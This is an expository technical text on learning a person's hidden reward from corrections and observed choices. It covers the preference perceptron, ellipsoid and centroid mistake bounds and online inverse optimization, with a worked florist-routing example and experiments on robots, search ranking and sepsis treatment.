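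The learner, which Shivaswamy and Joachims call the *preference perceptron*, keeps a weight vector w that starts at zero. It proposes the option x with the largest w·x. When the human returns another option, the learner adds to w the vector δ, which is the human's option minus its own. This update does not require α or the slacks. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same update as a step of gradient descent on 1 − w·δ, which is small when w scores the human's option well above the learner's.

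Coactive learning has no separate task reward, but the florist's problem still fits if the learner treats a route's task reward, R·x, as a third component of the route's vector. The true weight of this component is 1, so the latent reward becomes (−0.8, −0.1, 1). The learner doesn't use its knowledge of the third weight and learns it along with the other two.

On the wedding morning all four routes start with a score of zero. Suppose the car picks the school street. The florist takes the main road instead, which is better but not best. The car adds (0, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0, 0.3) to its weights and gets

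w = (−0.5, 0, −0.3).

The next morning brings the same task. The main road now has the highest score, so the car proposes it and loses 0.05. In this model the florist has no tolerance for small losses, and she shows the car the lane followed by the main road. The car adds (0, 0.5, 0.1) − (0, 0, 0), which gives

w = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.2).

| Route | Vector | Value to the florist | Score after one correction | Score after two |
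|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| School street, main road | (0.5, 0, 0.3) | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Lane, main road | (0, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Lane, school street, main road | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0 | −0.20 | 0.075 |

The car now picks the best route, but two of its three weights have the wrong sign: they reward cobbles and penalise finishing the task. On the next quiet day, when there is no task reward, the car therefore takes the lane needlessly. If quiet days and wedding mornings then alternate, and the car settles ties in favour of the main road, it needs seven more corrections, each for a loss of 0.05, before it gets both right. The total loss over the nine corrections is 0.55.

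### Why regret grows no faster than √T

The proof follows Novikoff's argument for the perceptron, with the human's gains in place of the margin. Let r be the length of the longest vector on any menu, and |θ*| the length of the latent reward.

- As before, each update raises the squared length of w by at most the squared length of δ. This is at most 4r², because δ is the difference of two vectors of length at most r. After T rounds, the length of w is therefore at most 2r√T.
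- Each update raises θ*·w by θ*·δ, which is exactly the human's gain. After T rounds, θ*·w equals the sum of all the gains. In the florist's case, the gains of 0.10 and 0.05 add up to 0.15, and (−0.8, −0.1, 1)·(−0.5, 0.5, −0.2) is also 0.15.
- A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the sum of the gains is at most 2r|θ*|√T.
- By the definition of slack, the sum of the gains equals α times the regret minus the sum of the slacks.

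Together these give

regret ≤ (2r|θ*|√T + sum of the slacks) / α.

Shivaswamy and Joachims bound the average loss per round. If there is no slack, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound holds for every α at once, even if the menu is new in every round.

The weights change only when the human makes a correction, so T can be replaced in the proof by the number of corrections K. This also yields a mistake bound. Suppose the human steps in only when the loss exceeds ε, and the corrections are strictly α-informative. Each gain is then more than αε, and the sum of the gains is more than Kαε but at most 2r|θ*|√K. It follows that

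K < 4r²|θ*|² / (α²ε²).

With lengths of at most 1 and optimal corrections (α = 1), this is the limit of 4/ε² from the perceptron argument. If corrections recover only half of the loss, the limit quadruples, from 399 mistakes to 1,599 at a tolerance of 0.1. The bounds can be very loose. For the florist's nine corrections, with α = ⅔, the regret bound is about 7.1, thirteen times the true total.

Because of the slack term, the preference perceptron tolerates human mistakes much better than a cutting-plane learner, which may never recover from one. If the florist is distracted and drives past the school, the perceptron's bound rises by 0.15/α, and later corrections can repair the weights. If the human keeps making such mistakes, the slacks add up in proportion to T, and the bound no longer forces the average loss towards zero. Silence about small losses has a similar effect. If the human ignores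 every loss up to ε, the slack in each silent round is at most αε, so these rounds together add at most εT to the bound.

If the human's choice of correction is partly random, the same bound holds for the expected regret as long as the *expected* gain satisfies the condition in each round.

### The lower bound needs a new dimension in every round

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no coactive learner can improve on √T regret in general. In their example, the menu in round t contains only a vector with 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, and its negative. Earlier rounds don't help the learner choose, because each round involves a component of θ* that has never mattered before. An adversary who knows how the learner works can set every component to 1/√T or −1/√T so that the learner always picks the wrong option. This θ* has length 1. The learner loses 2/√T in each of the T rounds, so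 its regret is 2√T, even though every correction is optimal. The upper bound for r = |θ*| = α = 1 is also 2√T.

The construction needs as many dimensions as there are rounds. With d fixed, the adversary runs out of new components after d rounds. If it uses ±1/√d instead, it can force a regret of 2√d and no more by this method. For twenty preferences that is about 8.9, however many rounds follow. The lower bound is therefore consistent with later proofs that regret can stay finite over unlimited rounds when d is fixed. In 2015, Shivaswamy and Joachims pointed out that the dimension in their argument grows with T, and asked whether better algorithms exist when it doesn't.

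They had a partial answer, a more elaborate perceptron that also keeps a d × d matrix recording the directions in which it has already been corrected. For losses that curve upwards strongly enough (*strongly convex* losses), its regret grows only with d·log T if there is no slack. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary regret, which adds up the losses without any such curve. In simulations with noiseless feedback, though, ordinary regret also appeared to grow logarithmically.

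### Search results and films

The theory assumes that people's behaviour reveals real improvements. To check this, Shivaswamy and Joachims used recordings of 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions with Google. For each question, the researchers moved all the results the student had clicked on to the top of the first list. Five assessors had ranked the same results by relevance. According to these rankings, the new list was better than Google's in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10% and equally good in the rest, mostly because the clicks hadn't changed the order. The inferred corrections stayed accurate for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten in reverse order or with the first two results swapped. Clicks can therefore be used as corrections, but roughly one in seven of those that changed the list's quality made it worse.

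The tests of the learner itself used simulated humans. One test used a Yahoo dataset of search queries, in which each page has a relevance rating from 0 to 4. When the simulated human followed a linear reward exactly, average loss fell towards zero, and the loss with α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the loss with α = 1, partly because the simulated human often did better than α required. When the human instead moved the five most relevant of the top ten pages to the front, average loss levelled off above zero, since no linear reward fits the ratings perfectly. Letting this human look through 25 pages instead of ten made the results slightly worse, because the ratings contain errors and a longer search finds more pages that are rated too highly.

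Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the perceptron with a support vector machine, a standard method for learning rankings, which they repeatedly retrained on all the corrections so far. With the noisy ratings, the perceptron had lower regret over most of the run and took about half an hour, while the support vector machine took 20 hours. A learner that tries random changes to its weights and is told which of two results is better did far worse. Shivaswamy and Joachims report that it needed about 28,000 rounds to reach a level that the perceptron reached in fewer than 100. Each correction gives the perceptron a direction in which to change its weights, which the other learner has to find by chance.

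In another simulation, the learner recommended films to about 3,000 people, with each person's reward fitted to their actual ratings. Average loss fell substantially within tens of recommendations, even when the corrections were only moderately good.

### Robots at the checkout and in the home

Improving a movement that a robot arm proposes is easier than demonstrating the best one, which is hard because the human has to get the position of every joint right at every moment. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied the preference perceptron to Baxter, a two-armed robot, on 16 grocery checkout tasks. The robot had to learn, for example, to keep a knife away from people and an egg carton upright and low. The human could correct it by watching simulated movements in the robot's order of preference and clicking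 on the first that was better than the top one, or by taking hold of the arm and moving one point of its path.

An expert rated 1,300 movements from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of the robot's top choice as a share of the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Moving ordinary items | Moving items near fragile objects and the like | Moving dangerous items near people | Mean |
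|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Learner that treats each correction as optimal | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Preference perceptron | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The third method received the same kind of feedback as the perceptron but gained little from it. It tried to make every correction the best movement in its situation, but the corrections were only improvements, so they soon contradicted each other. Research on robots still relies on the distinction between a better movement and the best one. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a study of 876 corrections by 120 people, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume only that a correction is better than the movement it replaced.

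*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added 35 household tasks on a PR2 robot, such as pouring water and carrying liquids past a laptop. The robot's arms can't be moved freely by hand, so people corrected its path by dragging points on a screen. The perceptron again did better than the alternatives on 2,100 rated movements. Training on other tasks improved its early performance on new ones, though less so when both the object and the surroundings were new. With enough feedback, a learner without that training did as well.

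In the 2013 experiments, five users with no connection to the project trained Baxter on ten tasks, stopping when they were satisfied with its top choice. On average, a task took about three clicks on a better movement, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes. Individual users averaged between 3.5 and 8.7 corrections per task, and people corrected the arm by hand more often on difficult tasks. Afterwards they rated the movements they had taught at 3.8 out of 5 on average, so these counts measure how soon people found the robot good enough, not how soon it found the best movement.

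## 2017: a bound on mistakes when tasks come in any order

The limit on the preference perceptron's mistakes is proportional to 1/ε². In 2017, Amin and colleagues proved a limit that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but roughly with the square of d, the number of unknown preferences.

Here "nature" chooses the tasks, whereas the learner chose them when it found the reward by binary search. The proof holds even if nature chooses them adversarially. The human still demonstrates an optimal policy only if the loss exceeds ε. The states, the actions and the discount factor stay the same from task to task, but the starting point, R and the connections between the roads may all change.

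Nature could repeat a single task forever, in which case the learner would copy the first demonstration, make no more mistakes and learn nothing further about θ*. The learner is likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, but each mistake rules out some of the rewards it still considered possible. The mistake bound limits the number of these mistakes.

Amin and colleagues do the analysis for menus of occupancy vectors. The absolute values of each vector's entries sum to at most 1, and every component of θ* is between −1 and 1.

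### The ellipsoid algorithm

The learner could store the exact knowledge set, but this gains a new face with almost every demonstration. Amin and colleagues' learner stores an ellipsoid that contains it. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, and it takes only a centre c and a d × d matrix Q to describe one: it consists of all θ with (θ − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid around the cube of possible rewards. This is the ball of radius √d around zero, so c = 0 and Q is d times the identity matrix.
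2. Propose the option x with the largest value of (c + R)·x. (The published pseudocode omits R here, but the proof needs it.)
3. If the human says nothing, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
4. If the human demonstrates, let δ be the human's vector minus the learner's, and keep only the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c)·δ ≥ 0.
5. Replace this half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it.

The last step has a closed formula. With s = √(δᵀQδ) and d of at least 2, the new centre and matrix are

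c′ = c + Qδ / ((d + 1)s) and Q′ = d²/(d² − 1) · (Q − 2/(d + 1) · Qδ(Qδ)ᵀ/s²).

On the florist's wedding morning, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius √2. The car proposes the school street, and the florist shows it the lane, so δ = (−0.5, 0.5). The formula moves the guess from (0, 0) to (−0.33, 0.33). Some days later, the car has to deliver glass vases, and R is −0.2 for the lane and 0 for the school street. The car still takes the lane because its guess implies that the florist likes cobbles. The lane is worth −0.15 to her, so she shows the car the main road.

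| Stage | Guess c | Area of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 6.28 |
| After the wedding morning | (−0.33, 0.33) | 4.84 |
| After the vases | (−0.56, −0.11) | 3.72 |

The guess now has the right signs and is not far from her true θ* of (−0.8, −0.1), but the ellipse is still almost as large as the original square, which had an area of 4. The two demonstrations, together with the fact that she only steps in when the loss exceeds 0.1, confine θ* to a triangle of area 0.08. In exchange for memory use that never grows, the learner wastes information by always cutting through the centre, even when the feedback would justify a deeper cut, and by drawing each new ellipse larger than the half it has to cover.

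### Why the mistakes run out

No cut removes the true reward θ*. As in the florist's first correction, R cancels and every mistake implies (θ* − c)·δ > ε, so θ* lies in the half that the learner keeps.

Rewards close to θ* survive as well. Suppose a cut removes some θ, which means that (θ − c)·δ < 0. Subtract this from the previous inequality:

(θ* − θ)·δ > ε.

The absolute values of δ's entries sum to at most 2, because δ is the difference of two vectors that each have a sum of absolute values of at most 1. The left side is therefore at most twice the largest difference between matching components of θ and θ*. So the learner removes θ only if some component differs by more than ε/2, and it keeps every possible reward in the cube of side length ε centered at θ*. If θ* is at a corner of the original cube of possible rewards, only part of this smaller cube lies inside the original, but that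 part contains a ball of radius ε/4.

Each mistake nevertheless shrinks the ellipsoid. By a standard result from linear programming, its new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one. For ten preferences this factor is 0.956, so a mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume. (The florist's ellipses shrink faster than the guarantee, to 77% each time instead of 85%.)

The volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. The ellipsoid starts with radius √d and always contains a ball of radius ε/4, so its volume can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)ᵈ. If M is the number of mistakes, taking logarithms gives

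M / (2(d + 1)) ≤ d·ln(4√d/ε), and so M ≤ 2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the right side is about 1,065. Lowering ε to 0.01 adds only 507. The florist, with two preferences and a tolerance of 0.1, steps in at most 48 times.

A perceptron-style learner can also handle task rewards if it is given ε. After each mistake, it adds (ε/4)·δ to its guess c. Because (θ* − c)·δ > ε and δ has length at most 2, this lowers the squared distance between c and θ* by more than ε²/4. The squared distance starts at no more than d, so the learner makes fewer than 4d/ε² mistakes. With ε = 0.1 and ten preferences, that limit is 4,000, compared with 1,065 for the ellipsoid. With a thousand preferences, the perceptron-style learner has the lower limit, at 400,000 compared with 14.3 million.

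### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

When the learner chose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needed did not depend on the number of states. Amin and colleagues show that an adversary who chooses the tasks can force any learner, even a randomised one, to make a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/ε).

Each menu in the construction has only two options, the zero vector and a vector with 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so the learner in effect has to guess whether θ*ⱼ + Rⱼ is positive. Nature draws each component of θ* at random between −1 and 1 and goes through the components in phases of d rounds, one round per component.

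In the first phase R is zero. The learner knows nothing about the sign of θ*ⱼ, so any guess is wrong half the time. It then learns the sign from the human's response. If the component is positive, between 0 and 1, nature sets Rⱼ = −½ in the second phase. The sum θ*ⱼ + Rⱼ is then equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½, so the learner is again wrong half the time. In the third phase nature shifts the sum to between −¼ and ¼, and so on. This is the binary search from the earlier papers, but here nature uses it to force mistakes. Nature also asks about only one component at a time, which produces the factor d.

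A wrong guess counts as a mistake only if the sum is more than ε away from zero. When the sum lies between −h and h, the probability of a mistake is ½(1 − ε/h), which is at least ¼ as long as h ≥ 2ε. The learner therefore makes at least d/4 mistakes per phase on average, and there are about log₂(1/ε) phases. The full proof also allows for the human's silence, which doesn't reveal the sign when the sum is close to zero, and this reduces the number of phases to log₂(2/(5ε)), rounded down. In the example with d = 10 and ε = 0.1, there are two phases, so the learner makes at least five mistakes on average. Because this average is over randomly drawn rewards, at least one θ* must cause that many.

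Each menu in this proof corresponds to a map, though other menus may not. The car starts at the depot, which is the reference state, and can either stay there or move permanently to street j. Staying produces the menu's zero vector, and moving produces its other vector. The lower bound therefore holds for Markov decision processes, the formal name for environments with states, actions and rewards, even if there are only two actions.

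Amin and colleagues prove more generally that any menu of non-negative vectors x, each with entries adding up to some σ ≤ 1, corresponds to some environment. Each vector becomes an action at the depot that keeps the car there with probability (1 − σ)/(1 − γσ) and sends it permanently to street j with probability (1 − γ)xⱼ/(1 − γσ). For example, when γ = 0.5, the occupancies (0.25, 0.5) come from an action that keeps the car at the depot with probability 0.4, sends it to the school street with probability 0.2 and sends it to the lane with probability 0.4.

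### Cutting through the centroid

The bounds of 5 and 1,065 are far apart, and the gap widens with d because one grows like d and the other like d². A theorem Grünbaum proved in 1960 closes most of this gap. The derivation below combines that theorem with the argument above, but Amin and colleagues do not claim this result.

The learner could store the exact knowledge set instead of an ellipsoid and use the set's *centroid* as the guess c. The centroid is the point where the set would balance if its density were uniform. The knowledge set is convex because it is a cube with pieces sliced off along flat planes. By Grünbaum's theorem, as stated in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (2016), any plane through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. A mistake therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the knowledge set's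 volume, whatever the dimension.

The worst shape is a cone. Its centroid lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base, so a cut through the centroid parallel to the base separates a smaller cone with (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the volume. This fraction is 4/9 in a triangle and 39% in ten dimensions, and it never falls below 1/e because (1 + 1/d)ᵈ < e. *Centroids and equilibrium points of convex bodies* (2024) uses the same inequality to make the bound in Grünbaum's result independent of dimension. The proof that no convex body does worse starts from Brunn's theorem: if we slice a convex body into parallel layers, the (d − 1)-th root of a layer's volume is a concave function of the layer's position. In a cone this root changes at a constant rate, which is the extreme case.

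The rest is the same calculation as for the ellipsoid. The knowledge set starts as a cube of volume 2ᵈ. It always contains a cube with sides of length ε/2, the part around θ* that no cut can remove. With M mistakes,

M·ln(1/(1 − 1/e)) ≤ d·ln(4/ε), and so M ≤ 2.18·d·ln(4/ε).

With ten preferences and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives at most 80 mistakes.

| Preferences d | Tolerance ε | Perceptron-style learner | Ellipsoid | Centroid |
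|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 1,065 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 400,000 | 1,571 | 131 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 400,000 | 14.3 million | 8,042 |

For small ε, the centroid bound is about six times the lower bound, so no learner could improve on it by more than a constant factor.

An ellipsoid update takes a number of multiplications proportional to d², but the exact centroid of a set with many faces is so hard to compute that *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015) calls the centroid method impractical. The learner can instead estimate the centroid by averaging random points from the knowledge set. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) cites a theorem by Bertsimas and Vempala (2004) showing that cuts near the centroid still remove a fixed share of the volume. The limit on mistakes therefore remains proportional to d, with a larger constant.

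### Few mistakes and a wrong reward

None of these bounds guarantees that the learner finds θ*. After the vases, the florist's car estimates that the school street is worth −0.56 to her, but the true value is −0.8. If all its later tasks are weddings, vases or quiet days, it will never make another mistake, and its estimate will stay off by 0.24. On wedding mornings it takes the lane and then the school street, which loses her 0.05 in reward, and on the other days it correctly stays on the main road.

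The error can still cause a mistake years later. Suppose that one day R is 0.58 for the school street and 0 for the lane. The car now estimates that the school street is slightly better than the main road, at 0.01 against 0. But the school street is worth −0.11 to the florist, so she has to step in.

Amin and colleagues prove that a learner which can no longer make a mistake in *any* task, however it breaks ties, has found every component of θ* to within ε. If component j were off by more than that, nature could set R = −c, as in the fixed environment, to make the learner indifferent, and offer the two-option menu for j. The human would lose more than ε from one of the options, and the learner might pick it. But the learner cannot tell when it has reached this point.

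### From whole policies to single trips

So far the human has inspected an entire policy and returned an exact occupancy vector. In practice, the florist sees the car make one trip and can show it one trip in return. If traffic is unpredictable, a good policy can lead to a bad trip, so she can't judge the policy by the outcome of one trip. Amin and colleagues therefore let the human judge each action. The learner makes a mistake in state s if its action there is more than ε worse than the best action, assuming optimal behaviour from then on.

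The human must then demonstrate from s, the state where the learner went wrong, and not from the beginning of the trip. Suppose a burst pipe closes the main road one day in twenty, and the car turns the wrong way when it gets there. If the florist started again from the depot on another day, she would probably find the road open, and her trip wouldn't show which way to turn when it is closed. Starting again also biases the comparison, because she demonstrates only after spotting an error, so the trips she shows aren't a fair sample. In expectation, she might even collect less reward than the car did.

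When she starts from s, the old argument applies. Write V(s) for the value of the learner's policy from s, V*(s) for the best possible value and Q*(s, a) for the value of taking the learner's action a and behaving optimally afterwards. Then

V(s) ≤ Q*(s, a) < V*(s) − ε,

so the learner's policy as a whole is more than ε worse than the best one for a trip that begins in s. It makes no difference that s depends on chance and on the learner's own behaviour. The mistake bound holds for any starting point that nature might choose, including this one.

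One trip is still only a random sample of the human's occupancy vector, and a cut based on an unlucky sample could remove θ* for good. The learner therefore collects n mistakes before it makes a cut, and averages them. This works even if the tasks differ, because the guess c doesn't change in the meantime, and each of the n mistakes satisfies (θ* − c)·δ > ε, which no longer contains R. The average has the same margin of ε. The proof divides this margin into three parts:

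- Demonstrations have to end at some point. Stopping after ln(6/ε)/(1 − γ) steps costs at most ε/3. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 this is 410 steps.
- By Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for observations that may depend on earlier ones, the sampling error is also at most ε/3 with high probability, provided n is large enough.
- The remaining ε/3 protects θ* and its surroundings, so there are at most 2d(d + 1)·ln(12√d/ε) cuts.

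The total number of mistakes is the number of cuts times n, and this product is of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The bound now grows as 1/ε² rather than logarithmically in 1/ε, because averaging out noise to a precision of ε takes about 1/ε² samples.

The constant in the published theorem appears to be wrong. The theorem sets n to a logarithm divided by 32ε², which gives 34 mistakes per cut for ten preferences, ε = 0.1 and 95% certainty. But in the proof, a single sample can be off by as much as 4, and Azuma's inequality then requires n to be 288/ε² times the logarithm, or about 313,000. With 1,306 cuts, this raises the guarantee from 44,000 mistakes to about 409 million. A sharper form of the inequality would make n about four times smaller, but that would still allow far too many mistakes for any florist. The learner also keeps acting on the same wrong guess while it collects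 a batch, so it can make the same bad turn every time.

### What the human has to judge

One of the paper's three reviewers for NIPS 2017 asked Amin and colleagues whether the single-trip version was stricter than the original, since an error in a state the learner rarely reaches barely lowers the value of its policy. The published paper describes judging single actions as a noisy version of judging whole policies. The two are connected because a policy's loss is the expected sum of its actions' shortfalls, each multiplied by γ once for every earlier step.

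The connection also supports the reviewer's point. Suppose the wrong turn at the burst pipe falls 0.2 short of the best action, and the car reaches the pipe on its second decision. The florist counts a mistake because 0.2 exceeds her tolerance of 0.1. But the turn lowers the value of the policy by only 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005, so a florist who judged whole policies would ignore it. The single-trip version can also be more lenient. If every action falls short by just under ε, she never steps in, although the discounted shortfalls add up to almost ε/(1 − γ), which is twice her tolerance for γ = 0.5 and a hundred times her tolerance for γ = 0.99.

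The same reviewer wanted a concrete example to support the claim that this kind of supervision is reasonable. Amin and colleagues offer the badly parked car and argue that the human only has to say yes or no. But answering requires a demanding comparison. To judge a policy, the florist has to know how well the best policy would have done, and to judge a turn, she has to know how much reward it will lose in the long run if the car drives perfectly afterwards. The proof requires all her judgments to be correct, though people often make mistakes.

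Another reviewer found it hard to tell whether the method would be tractable in interesting domains, and the third asked for empirical results, which the paper does not include.

### Preferences that depend on the context

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019), Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues added experiments and extended the ellipsoid algorithm to humans whose preferences change with circumstances that the learner can observe. Their main example is medicine, where a patient's age and weight affect what a doctor considers a healthy blood pressure.

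The florist might mind the school street only on school days. Her preferences then form a table with one row for school days, (−0.8, −0.1), and one for holidays, (0, −0.1). A *context* is a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each row counts. If the school closes at noon, the weights might be ½ and ½, and her reward would be (−0.4, −0.1).

With m rows and k columns, there are mk unknown numbers. The value of a policy is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight of its row and by the policy's discounted total for its column. The products of weights and totals form a vector with mk entries, which replaces the occupancy vector in Amin and colleagues' proof. The rest of the proof is almost unchanged and gives a bound of order m²k²·log(mk/((1 − γ)ε)) on the number of mistakes. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts.

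Belogolovsky and colleagues also allow the human's preferences to vary a little from round to round, as they would if several doctors took turns. The learner again averages batches of demonstrations. But the guarantee requires every entry of the table to stay within (1 − γ)ε/(8k) of its true value. With three features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.0004, so the guarantee doesn't cover doctors who disagree noticeably.

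They compared the ellipsoid with *descent methods*, which repeatedly change the table W in small steps to reduce the amount by which the learner's policy beats the human's under the learner's estimate of the reward. This amount is zero for the true table, since no policy beats the human's there. It is also convex in W, so small steps downhill can't get stuck in a local dip. Each step's direction comes from the difference between the learner's vector and the human's, as in the perceptron. Single trips are enough because random errors in the steps cancel out over time.

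In theory, the ellipsoid method should need fewer demonstrations when the human can supply exact discounted totals, because the number grows like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². When the human can only show trips, all the methods need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations.

The first comparison used a simulated three-lane motorway. The learner drove a car that could leave the road, and it had to avoid a slower car. The reward depended on its speed, whether it stayed on the road and whether it crashed. The priorities depended on the context. For example, an ambulance might cut across the grass to save time, while a bus should stay on the road and drive safely. A simulated expert checked the learner's policy in each new context and supplied exact totals only if the policy was too far from optimal.

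All the methods eventually drove as well as the expert, but the descent methods needed fewer demonstrations than the ellipsoid method. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the descent methods went back over all the earlier demonstrations until their estimate settled, whereas the ellipsoid method used each demonstration for one cut and then discarded it. Amin and colleagues' proof still holds if demonstrations are reused. If the centre of the ellipsoid contradicts an old demonstration, the learner can cut again along the same δ without asking the human for another demonstration, and the extra cut counts towards the same overall limit. Belogolovsky and colleagues did not test such a learner.

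They left the ellipsoid out of their medical experiments because it needs an expert who constantly monitors the learner. Hospital records contain many past treatments, but they don't provide an expert to correct new ones. They first built a simulator from the records of sepsis patients, in which they knew the true reward. A descent method soon learned to treat new simulated patients almost optimally, even though it often chose different actions from the expert. A neural network trained to copy the expert's actions did almost perfectly on the patients it had seen, but needed far more data to treat new ones well.

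The last experiment used the real treatments of 14,591 patients. For patients in a separate test group, the learners had to predict which of five dose ranges the doctors had chosen for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Descent method, neural network from context to reward | 84% |
| Neural network that copies the doctors' actions | 73% |
| Descent method, linear table from context to reward | 45% |

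All the guarantees assume the linear table, which did worst by a wide margin. In the simulator, treatment had been nearly optimal even when agreement with the expert was low, so 45% agreement doesn't prove that the linear learner would have treated these patients badly. Nobody knows the true reward for real patients, so Belogolovsky and colleagues could measure only agreement.

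## 2017–2021: learning an objective from observed choices

*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a map service that can learn what a driver wants without any corrections. The service suggests a route, the driver takes the one they like best, and the service records that choice. The service has data on each route's travel time, traffic and number of turns, but not on how much these matter to the driver.

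Researchers call the problem *online inverse linear optimization*. As in the 2017 setting, the learner recommends the best option under its current estimate c of θ*, and an adversary may choose the menus. Unlike in that setting, the learner then sees the human's best option in every round, whether or not its own recommendation was good.

In Amin and colleagues' setting, the florist would have said nothing if the car had proposed the lane on the wedding morning. In the new setting, the learner sees that she would take the lane herself, so it learns that the lane is at least as good as each of the other three routes. These comparisons imply θ₁ ≤ −0.6 and θ₂ ≥ −0.2, which shrinks the knowledge set from a square of area 4 to a rectangle of area 0.48.

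In exchange, the learner gets a weaker guarantee. A demonstration after a mistake proves that the learner's choice lost more than ε in value, whereas an observed choice proves only that the human's option is at least as good as the learner's. The two options might differ in value by 0.5 or by a billionth. This weaker guarantee matters more than how often the human gives feedback, because the learners below change their estimates only when the two choices differ, and the human could therefore stay silent whenever she agrees.

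Both settings share the inequality behind the earlier cuts. With δ again standing for the human's option minus the learner's, it is

(θ* − c)·δ ≥ (θ* + R)·δ = loss ≥ 0.

The work in this section has no task reward. But R cancels on the left side of this inequality, so any argument that uses only the inequality also covers tasks with a task reward.

### A loss that the learner can compute

The learner never observes its loss, but it can compute how badly its estimate explains the human's choice. The *suboptimality loss* of an estimate c is the highest value c assigns to any option on the menu, minus the value it assigns to the human's choice. On the wedding morning, the guess (0, 0) assigns 0.30 to the school street and 0.10 to the florist's lane, which the human chose, so its suboptimality loss is 0.20. The true reward always has a suboptimality loss of zero.

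Minimising this loss alone would not be enough. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) point out in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* that when there is no task reward, the estimate c = 0 minimises the loss on every menu because it makes all options worth nothing.

Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, the full version of a 2017 conference paper by Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, avoid the problem by bounding the suboptimality loss and the actual loss together. The two add up to the left side of the inequality above:

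(θ* − c)·δ = suboptimality loss + loss.

For the wedding morning, (θ* − c)·δ = (−0.8, −0.1)·(−0.5, 0.5) = 0.35, which splits into parts of 0.20 and 0.15. Neither part can be negative, so an upper bound on the sum of (θ* − c)·δ over all rounds also bounds the regret.

Gradient descent provides such a limit. After each round the learner adds ηδ to c, where η is a small step size. If the result is no longer a reward it considers possible, it moves to the nearest one that is. Suppose θ* and all the options have length at most 1, and the learner starts at c = 0. Then

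|new c − θ*|² ≤ |c − θ*|² − 2η(θ* − c)·δ + 4η².

The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below zero. Adding up all T rounds and dividing by 2η therefore gives

total of (θ* − c)·δ ≤ 1/(2η) + 2ηT.

With η = 1/(2√T), the right side is 2√T. The proof works for any δ, so it applies here even though the learner's estimate influences δ.

For the same limits on length, Shivaswamy and Joachims had already proved a regret bound of 2√T for the preference perceptron with optimal corrections. Gradient descent can also use prior knowledge about θ*. For rewards whose components are non-negative and add up to 1, Bärmann and colleagues also give a method called *multiplicative weights*. It raises a feature's weight by a small percentage if the human's option had more of that feature than the learner's, and lowers it if the human's option had less. Its regret is at most 2K√(T·ln d),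 where K is the largest difference between two options in any one feature. The bound for gradient descent depends on the length of the whole difference vector, which can be √d times as large as K. With a thousand features, the bound for multiplicative weights can be about a thirteenth as large.

If every wrong choice costs at least some amount Δ, multiplicative weights makes at most 2K√(T·ln d)/Δ of them. (The published corollary has Δ under the square root, which doesn't follow from its proof.)

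### Simulated shoppers and drivers

Bärmann and colleagues tested their methods on simulated humans who always chose optimally. In one test, 500 customers with random budgets each bought the best selection they could afford from 50 divisible goods at changing prices. All the customers valued the goods the same way, and the learner had to infer these values. The values added up to 1, so the losses in the table are shares of the value of the whole stock, averaged per customer over 50 simulated shops.

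| Learner | First 5 customers | First 50 | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0.06 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Gradient descent | 0.06 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Estimate that best explains all choices so far | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

In a larger test with 1,000 indivisible goods, the learner's choices became almost optimal, although its estimate never reached the true values. The absolute differences between the estimated and true values levelled off at a total of about 0.1. When the feedback stopped after 100 customers, choices based on the last estimate were still almost as good for the other 900 as choices based on the true values.

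In another test, the learner had to infer travel times on a street map of Chicago from the routes of 60 simulated drivers, who always took the fastest route. When congestion gradually doubled the times on the busiest 5% of streets, the learner's loss barely increased. When the times on those streets suddenly rose a thousandfold, the average loss over the 60 drivers was about eight times as high as without congestion. The bounds above assume a fixed θ*, so they don't apply here, but a similar bound holds if the total change in θ* is limited.

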